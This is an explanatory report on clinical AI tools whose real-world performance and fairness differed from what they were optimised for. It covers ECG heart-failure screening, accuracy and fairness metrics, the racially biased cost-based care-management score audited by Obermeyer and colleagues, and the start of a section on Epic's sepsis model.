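# Clinical AI tools whose performance and fairness in use differed from what they were built to optimise

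## What a clinical AI tool is trained to do and how its success is measured

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that turn patient data into something a person can act on, such as a risk estimate, a mark on a scan or a written answer. Developers build most of them with machine learning. They collect past cases with recorded answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches those answers as closely as it can. Hospitals buy the tools for a purpose that the recorded answers only partly capture, and often judge them by statistics that measure something different from both.

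### The tools and their users

Risk scores run inside the electronic health record. They use data the hospital already collects (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, pulse and blood pressure) to calculate a number for each patient, which may change several times a day. Hospitals use them to warn of sudden decline, predict readmission and identify patients for extra support. Many come from the company that supplies the record system, but hospitals also buy scores from other firms or build their own. Managers and committees choose the score, and nurses and doctors on the ward have to deal with its alerts.

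Image-reading tools work on X-rays, scans, retinal photographs and similar recordings. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisations of AI-enabled devices from 576 manufacturers up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The makers range from start-ups to old scanner companies that add software to machines they already sell. Radiology departments and screening programmes are the usual customers.

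Language-model assistants answer questions and draft text. Their developers train them first to predict the next word in a large body of writing and then to give answers that human or automatic graders prefer, so the training seldom takes account of a patient's later health. The American Medical Association (2026), in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% of the physicians it surveyed use AI professionally, most often to summarise research or write up care. Patients also use this kind of software directly, without going through a hospital. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions.

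### Goal, label, metric and effect

This report distinguishes four aspects of a clinical AI tool. The intended goal is what users want from the tool. The training label is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. The reported metric is the figure a developer cites to show that the model predicts well. The effect on patients is any change in their health caused by using the tool.

A fairly uncontroversial example is software that looks for a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the ten-second tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The goal is earlier treatment. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* that weak pumping is common and treatable but often goes undiagnosed, especially early on, when the symptoms could mean many things. An ultrasound scan of the heart,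 called an echocardiogram, can show whether the heart is pumping weakly, but doctors don't scan everyone.

Developers collect ECGs from patients who also had an echocardiogram, which measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. They label each ECG positive if the ejection fraction was at or below a chosen cut-off. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that used cut-offs of 35%, 40% and 50%. A patient with an ejection fraction of 45% would be labelled positive at the 50% cut-off but negative at the other two. The label is close to the goal but not identical to it, because it doesn't show whether a patient would benefit from treatment.

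Bollmann and colleagues cite a test of an FDA-cleared version of the software on 13,960 patients in four US health systems. It flagged 84.5% of the patients with a low ejection fraction and did not flag 83.6% of those without. Of the patients it flagged, 30.5% had the condition. These figures exclude 2,040 of the 16,000 tracings because they did not meet the software's input requirements. In an analysis that took unusable tracings into account, the software found 76.5% of cases, which is closer to what a hospital would get.

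In EAGLE, a randomised trial with 22,641 primary-care patients, clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram after a positive result, and a reminder if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The odds of a new diagnosis rose by about a third. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar randomised trial on hospital wards in Taiwan, where new diagnoses came at 1.5 times the usual rate. In both trials, roughly half of the flagged patients had no further workup. A new diagnosis is a process measure (something clinicians do or record), not a patient outcome such as death or a hospital stay for heart failure. Bollmann and colleagues point out that neither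 trial was designed to show a benefit in patient outcomes. The ECG tool has a sensible label and good metrics, but it is not yet known whether it improves patients' health.

Good metrics can't replace that knowledge either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep predicting well after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients through the treatment decisions it guides. With other tools, the problem arises earlier, in the prediction itself. One care-management score predicted cost when its users wanted to find the sickest patients, and sepsis alerts performed worse in new hospitals than their vendor had reported.

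### Measures of accuracy

Results from ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrate the definitions with real counts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The developers had not used these women's data to build the model, so this was an external validation, meaning a test of a finished model on patients from another place or period.

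ADNEX produces a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at or above which it flags a patient. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer (true positives, TP) and 164 did not (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer (false negatives, FN) and 296 did not (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | In words | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
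| Sensitivity | share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414/434 = 95% |
| Specificity | share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 296/460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 414/578 = 72% |

Choosing a threshold is a judgement about harm. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for every cancer that gets the right one. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for ADNEX anywhere from 5% to 40%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, and lowers specificity or leaves it unchanged.

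The figure that developers quote most often involves no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1,\; Y_j = 0)$$

Here S is the score, and Y is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for a patient without it. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and the model gave the woman with cancer the higher score in about 91% of them.

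AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect where the alert threshold is set or whether that threshold is any good. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every ADNEX score by 100. The AUROC stays the same, but no woman can now score above 1%, so at the 10% threshold the tool flags nobody and misses all 434 cancers.

AUROC is equally silent on how common the condition is, since the definition always draws one patient with it and one without. PPV depends heavily on that. If p is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, then

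$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The ECG figures above imply that about 8% of patients had a weak heart. In a population where 2% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of just under 10% instead of 30.5%, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. The AUROC, which was 0.919 in the four-site test, would not change as long as the distribution of scores within each group, sick and healthy, stayed the same.

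Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC correctly measures ranking even when a condition is rare, though some researchers conclude that it misleads in such cases. They add that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. Both points seem right, so a developer who reports only AUROC still has to show that the model is useful.

Calibration is the agreement between the outcome a score predicts and the outcome observed among patients with that score. If a model has perfect calibration, 20% of the patients who score 20% have the condition. ADNEX ranked patients well but underestimated their risk, with 23% more cancers among the women than its scores predicted in total. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk has perfect calibration but cannot tell any two of them apart, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) observe in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.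 Poor calibration does harm at the decision threshold, because patients whose risk the model understates can fall below it. When Van Calster and colleagues rescaled ADNEX to fit the new patients, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and specificity fell, with no change in AUROC.

### Measures of fairness

An average over all patients can hide a group for whom the tool works badly. A subgroup audit therefore computes performance separately by race, sex, age or another trait, and then compares the groups (G below) on one or more of these measures, where t is the threshold:

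- Calibration by group requires that a score mean the same thing for everyone: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g.
- Equal sensitivity requires that sick patients have the same chance of a flag whatever their group: P(S ≥ t | Y = 1, G = g) is the same for all g.
- Equal share selected, also called statistical parity, requires that the tool flag the same fraction of each group, sick or not: P(S ≥ t | G = g) is the same for all g.

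All but the last depend on Y, which in practice is usually the training label. Label-choice bias occurs when that label differs from the intended goal by different amounts in different groups. A score can then pass an audit against the label it was trained on and still treat one group unfairly.

The measures also conflict with each other. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, with 1,000 people in each, and a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups.

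| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Without it | 800 | 950 |
| True positives (80% of those with it) | 160 | 40 |
| False positives (10% of those without it) | 80 | 95 |
| Flagged in all | 240 | 135 |
| PPV | 160/240 = 67% | 40/135 = 30% |

A flag in group A is right two times in three, and in group B less than one time in three, although the tool treats the sick alike and the healthy alike. Odds show why this has to happen:

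$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The last fraction is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in both groups. Multiplying by 8 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1 for group A, and odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19 for group B. As long as the tool finds some cases and raises some false alarms, two groups with the same sensitivity and specificity but different prevalence must have different PPVs.

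Correcting one measure worsens another. To raise group B's PPV to 67% while finding 40 of its 50 cases, the tool would have to limit false positives in that group to 20, a specificity of 98%. Healthy people in group A would then be nearly five times as likely as those in group B to be falsely flagged. Flagging 240 people in each group would equalise the share selected, but group B has only 50 cases, so its PPV could not exceed 21%.

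Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out this relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists had shown that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the company replied that its PPVs were equal. Both were correct, because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. If a score is calibrated within each group, the groups cannot have both the same average score among their sick members and the same average score among their healthy members, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence.

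Petersen and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated by group and also have equal error rates at a given threshold, though people often take the theorem to rule this out. The theorem concerns average scores, while error rates depend only on which side of the threshold a patient falls. In the example above, flagged patients in group A could have higher scores than flagged patients in group B, and every score could be accurate. They also show that even a model that gives each patient's true risk can select one group far out of proportion to its share of the illness.

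So a difference in PPV between groups is weak evidence of a faulty model until we know the prevalence in each. Which measure matters most depends on what happens to flagged patients. If they get extra care, the patients harmed are the sick ones the tool misses, so sensitivity matters most. If they get an invasive test, false positives matter more. Small groups also make the estimates noisier, a problem Ferrara (2026) stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Group B's sensitivity of 80% is based on only 50 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

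### Material gaps and the evidence for them

A gap between what a developer optimised or reported and what happened in use is material if it would change a decision about who gets attention, how many alerts a nurse must answer, or whether a hospital keeps the tool. A drop in AUROC from a reported 0.82 to 0.80 in use would rarely be material. Both figures must also be based on the same outcome, counted in the same way, because otherwise the gap may come from the difference in counting.

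Research is independent if the developer neither employs the researchers nor pays for the study. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, checked author lists, funding and disclosures for papers on radiology products sold in Europe, and found that 188 of the 421 newer papers (45%) had no ties to the vendor. Independent researchers can still have a stake in the result, for example if their hospital has paid for the product or if it competes with their own.

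The kinds of evidence differ in how much they can show about patients. From least to most, roughly:

1. Surveys and public records show whether hospitals, vendors or regulators checked a tool, but not how it performed.
2. Theory shows what can happen under stated assumptions. Only observation shows that it does.
3. Written-case tests show how a language model answers a fixed description of a patient. Real patients may describe themselves quite differently.
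4. Experiments on image models, in which researchers vary the images or the training data, can show why a model errs. One common cause is a shortcut, a feature such as one hospital's scanner marking that predicts the label without reflecting the disease.
5. An audit with access to the training objective can compare the label with the intended goal and find out which patients lose by the difference.
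6. External validation measures accuracy on new patients, either from stored records or in silent mode, with the model running on live patients and its output hidden from clinicians.
7. Field studies follow a tool into a working clinic, where blurred photographs, slow connections and ignored alerts come into play. Many lack a comparison group.
8. Randomised trials assign patients or clinics by chance, so they can credit a change in outcomes to the tool, provided they measure outcomes.

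The order would be different for finding causes, because a trial that finds no benefit often doesn't show why, while an audit of the label may.

Few studies fall near the bottom of the list. About 24% of the radiology papers that Antonissen and colleagues reviewed went beyond the software's accuracy to its effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) found process or workflow measures in 13 of 275 publications and subgroup or equity analyses in 20, though these shares are approximate because much of the selection relied on keyword rules. None of the 16 studies of bias-reducing methods that Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) appraised in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* had reached testing in a live clinical workflow.

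## An audit with access to the training objective: the care-management score that predicted cost

Outside researchers rarely learn what a vendor trained its model to predict, so they usually have to guess at the cause when they find unfair results. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could investigate the cause directly because they had the input data, training label and outputs of one widely sold risk score, along with medical records of what happened to the patients afterwards. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

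Hospitals and insurers use the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the hospital used the score

Ideally, a hospital would give places in a care-management programme to the patients who would benefit most. Past records can't identify them, because they show each patient either with the programme or without it, not both. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and try to predict need. Insurance databases record the cost of care but not need, so many developers predict cost as a substitute, as *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes.

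Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital had contracts under which it bore some of the financial risk of all these patients' care. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed for a total of about 100,000 patient-years. Commercial plans insured 71% of them, and Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people, insured the rest.

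The hospital scored every patient during the programme's enrolment period. It automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The model takes in a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It uses these to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer left race out of the inputs.

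The researchers tested the score for bias with a version of calibration by group. If R is the score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, and Y is some outcome in the following year, a score without bias satisfies

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B]$$

In words, White and Black patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. The result depends entirely on what Y is.

The equation very nearly holds when the outcome is cost, so an auditor who checked the predictions against the training label would have passed the product. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

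The score fails when the outcome is health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

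Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions.

A little algebra shows how this turns an accurate cost forecast into a biased measure of health. Suppose, to simplify, that spending is proportional to illness, at k_W dollars per condition for White patients and k_B for Black patients. Patients with the same score have the same expected cost c, so they have c/k conditions on average, and

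$$\frac{H_B}{H_W} = \frac{c/k_B}{c/k_W} = \frac{k_W}{k_B}$$

where H is the number of conditions. The observed ratio of 4.8 to 3.8 corresponds to spending about a fifth less on each of a Black patient's conditions. A better cost model would not help. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank sicker Black patients level with healthier White ones for as long as the difference in spending lasted.

The study cannot determine how much each possible cause contributes to that difference. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance is not a cause, but insured people may still have no transport, childcare or time off work. Relations with doctors probably matter as well. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients had lower spending on specialists and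 planned hospital surgery and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis, which fits either explanation.

Simple averages would have hidden this. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions than White patients (1.9 on average against 1.2), so their scores should have exceeded White patients' scores by more than they did. But their scores were still slightly higher on average, as were their costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also accounted for 17.7% of patient-years above the 97th percentile, compared with 12% of all patient-years, so someone comparing only the share selected from each group might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

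The problem arose even though the algorithm did not use race. Adding race would have done little to fix it, because the algorithm predicted cost, and Black and White patients with the same score already had nearly the same costs. In other models, leaving race out can do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk model that relied on family history, which was less completely reported for Black participants. Black people made up 74.4% of the top half of predicted risk when the model included race, and 66.1% when it did not.

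This is a case of label-choice bias, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The problem extends beyond one hospital or product. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern in a public, nationally representative US survey, and showed that models trained on the survey to predict high spending reproduced it.

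### Retraining on a different label

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the score's 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, which can't be known in advance. The increase therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital shouldn't expect a new score to achieve it.

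In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested what a new score could achieve. They trained three models in the same way, without race, on a random two-thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They then took the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model in the remaining third of the data and calculated what share of each outcome those patients accounted for.

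| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The loss of accuracy depends on what the hospital wants to find. The top group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending and about two-fifths more of the chronic illness. Its share of avoidable costs, which a care-management programme has some hope of preventing, fell by half a percentage point.

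A finance department forecasting next year's total bill would have good reason to keep total cost as the label. For a hospital trying to keep people out of the emergency room, the best of the three labels is avoidable cost, which also selected 1.5 times as many Black patients as total cost did.

Some hospitals have no measure of health to train on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that they may still be able to improve a cost model by giving it less information. Let Y be the true goal (need), Y′ the label (cost), Z an input the developer might drop and X the remaining inputs. Provided the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z makes the prediction of need at least as good, in terms of squared error, whenever

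$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

An input should be removed if, among otherwise similar patients, it predicts cost and need in opposite directions. Past spending could be such an input. If two patients have the same recorded health but one spent much more last year, that patient will probably spend more next year too. But the higher spender may just have better access to care and be, if anything, less likely to fall seriously ill. In that case, including past spending would make the score better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

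A developer can calculate the right-hand side from the data but not the left-hand side, because it involves need, which the data don't measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check because Obermeyer's team had released a synthetic version of its dataset, with artificial patients who statistically resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the 128-input model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

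That result qualifies some advice from Obermeyer's own group. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations checking their algorithms, tells them to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts and not on the variables it uses, according to a passage quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). This seems right as a first priority, since a model trained on cost still predicts cost however few inputs it has. But the inputs can affect how much damage a bad label does. The commercial score already excluded race, so the comparison doesn't show how much that product would have gained from a shorter list of inputs.

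### How little the doctors corrected

The score did not decide enrolment alone. Doctors know things about their patients that claims data don't contain, so a hospital might hope they would notice a very sick patient with a middling score. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing the people who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by simulated rules.

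| How the places were filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule keeps the real enrolment rate at each level of the commercial score but picks patients at random. The Black share of actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher than under this rule. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share by 8.6 points, so doctors achieved about a tenth of the possible correction. The paper says they redressed a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate their effect, because it reports a P value of 0.83 for the difference,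 which is entirely compatible with chance.

The last column shows that enrolled patients accounted for no larger a share of the hospital's chronic illness than a random draw of people with similar scores would have. Besides doctors' decisions, enrolment depended on programme rules about practice site, nursing-home residence and continuous insurance, and on administrative obstacles and patient refusals that the data don't fully record. The comparison therefore shows that the whole process of human review, as this hospital ran it, barely changed the result, but it can't show how well the doctors judged individual patients.

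### The developer's case and the revised label

Cost was a reasonable label to try. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost was an efficient summary of a person's needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. The manufacturer was not unusual in choosing it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies have built similar models.

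The paper did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the software used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which health systems and doctors could address.

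The statement about cost is correct, as the calibration results show, but it only defends how well the model predicted its label. The hospital had bought the score to find patients with complex health needs. The clinical measures may well have been useful to doctors, but they didn't determine who crossed the 97th percentile. In a letter of October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators called on the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

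The case for using total cost is weaker than it looks, even on financial grounds. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes increase some spending, such as on primary care and help at home, in the hope of preventing crises that end in the emergency room. Enrolling a patient whose treatment is expensive but stable may save nothing.

The manufacturer responded more constructively in private than in public. After the researchers made contact, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same.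 This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

Vendors rarely replicate a critical study and help work on a remedy, and the replication makes the original finding hard to dismiss as an accident of one hospital. The 84% figure calls for more caution because it comes from a first experiment on stored data and was measured by the same kind of count that the new label was partly designed to predict. According to the paper, the researchers were continuing to work with the manufacturer, unpaid, and hoped to bring the improvements into a future version. The paper reports no results from a hospital that had used such a version.

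### Need, benefit and recorded illness

Predicting health instead of cost removes one of the developers' substitutions but leaves the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Suppose Y(0) is how a patient would fare without the programme and Y(1) is how the same patient would fare with it. Scores based on need rank people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the programme given what the hospital knows about them (X). To do the most good, a hospital would rank them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference the programme would make. A patient with advanced cancer may have severe needs that a care coordinator can do little about, while a less ill patient who keeps running out of insulin may gain a great deal.

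The two rankings can be unrelated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a US unemployment programme that used predictions of how long people would claim benefits. The predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped them. In health care, *On the impact of predictive analytics driven disease management interventions* notes that many disease-management programmes have shown little evidence of long-term savings, even among high-need patients, and suggests that perhaps only some of those patients can benefit.

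Obermeyer and colleagues measured which patients the score flagged and how ill they were, but not how much missing a place harmed Black patients. That harm can't be calculated from the 26.7% or the 46.5%, so these figures don't show whether a fairer share of places would improve health.

Ranking by benefit is difficult because real datasets are often too small to show who benefits, and past records can never show how the same person would fare both with and without help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that ranking by benefit produced better outcomes than ranking by risk, unless policymakers cared very strongly about helping high-risk people whether or not the help worked. But this conclusion relies partly on a simulated estimator that was more accurate than the available data could support. Many people also think the sickest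 have the first claim on help, which is a moral argument for ranking by need. A good measure of need may be the best label available to a hospital that can't run a trial of its own programme.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that researchers should judge algorithms by their consequences for patients rather than by statistics such as error rates. Their diabetes example shows that large calibration errors can have little effect on patients. Adding race to a badly calibrated screening model changed the recommendation for only 6% of people and raised the estimated overall benefit by 0.2%. The gain was small because the people affected were close to the screening threshold and had little to gain or lose from a test.

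That reassurance doesn't easily extend to care management. The diabetes threshold marks the point at which the benefits of a blood test equal its costs, but the 97th percentile reflects how many patients the hospital wants to put forward, so someone just below it may still benefit a lot from the program. Coots and colleagues treat the cost score as a real case of label bias that a better label can fix.

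Another objection to the health label is that a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, and a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared people's own reports of 37 conditions with their electronic records. For 29 of the 37, the records of people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were more likely to omit the condition, and these people were more often Black or Hispanic. The average effect was small, about 1% in a regression that adjusted for the mix of conditions, but the difference can be much larger for particular diseases. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans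 with diabetes.

A model trained on diagnoses will learn these omissions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates this with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. When the researchers checked its scores against blood tests as well as diagnoses, they found that the model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

If Black patients at Obermeyer's hospital also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded one (4.8 conditions against 3.8), and a label that counts diagnoses would correct only part of it. Blood pressure and laboratory results offer a partial check, because they require a visit but not a diagnosis, and they also show that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The objection therefore weakens the proposed remedy more than the finding.

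One way to avoid this problem is to use patients' own reports as the label. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did this with knee X-rays in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Doctors usually grade the severity of arthritis by visible features of the X-ray, but those grades don't explain much of the extra pain that Black patients report. The researchers trained a model to predict reported pain instead of the grade, and its scores accounted for more of that extra pain. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this study and the care-management one as evidence that training on the true goal can both reduce racial inequality and improve accuracy.

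### Cost scores since 2019

Predicting cost was still "a common strategy" for choosing care-management patients after the study, according to a review by Coots and colleagues that first appeared in December 2024. The 2021 playbook reports that its authors worked with dozens of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and regulators and found biased algorithms throughout the health system, though this is one group's experience rather than a survey.

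In February 2024 Wyden (2024), who chaired the US Senate Finance Committee, named Optum as the algorithm's developer and complained that "there was nobody watching" when it came into general use. Obermeyer, who led the audit, testified at the same hearing that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. If he could not find out, patients probably cannot either.

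Some newer systems predict outcomes other than cost. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, 2025) describes one from Waymark, a company that runs care management for people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for those with low incomes. The system estimates the risk of adverse events, rules out actions that look unsafe and recommends one of the rest. Using records of 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients, the developers compared the estimated value of its recommendations by age, sex and race, and found systematic differences. The older score lacked this kind of subgroup audit. However, Waymark carried out the audit itself, and the values are estimates from past records, not measured effects on patients.

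There is little independent evidence about the scores hospitals use in 2025 and 2026, and the 2019 case is still the standard example. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients from its data to test a method for spotting a biased label. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the hospital could have found the fault before deployment by comparing predicted cost with clinical need in each group. It adds that allocating places fairly might not lead to equal enrolment, because patients still have to be reachable, trust the programme, speak its language and find their way through the system.

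## External validations of the first Epic sepsis model and other vendor risk scores

Researchers without the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had can still measure a product's accuracy by comparing its scores for their own patients with those patients' recorded outcomes. Sometimes this is also enough to work out why the accuracy is poor. Several hospitals have used this method to test the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records.

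### Sepsis and how the model scored it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs badly enough to threaten life. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and no single test confirms it, so an alert is most useful if it reaches clinicians before they suspect sepsis.

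Epic built the first version of its model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a number from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Each x is an item in the record, such as age, pulse, a laboratory result or a drug, and each β is its weight. "Penalised" means training discourages large weights, so the model is less likely to fit quirks of the training data. The weights were the same at every hospital. The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes in most of the hospitals that tested it, and Epic suggested a threshold from 5 to 8 for alerting clinicians.

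The first Epic sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics, and its training label also depended on what clinicians did. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, whereas hospitals wanted to find sepsis that doctors hadn't yet noticed.

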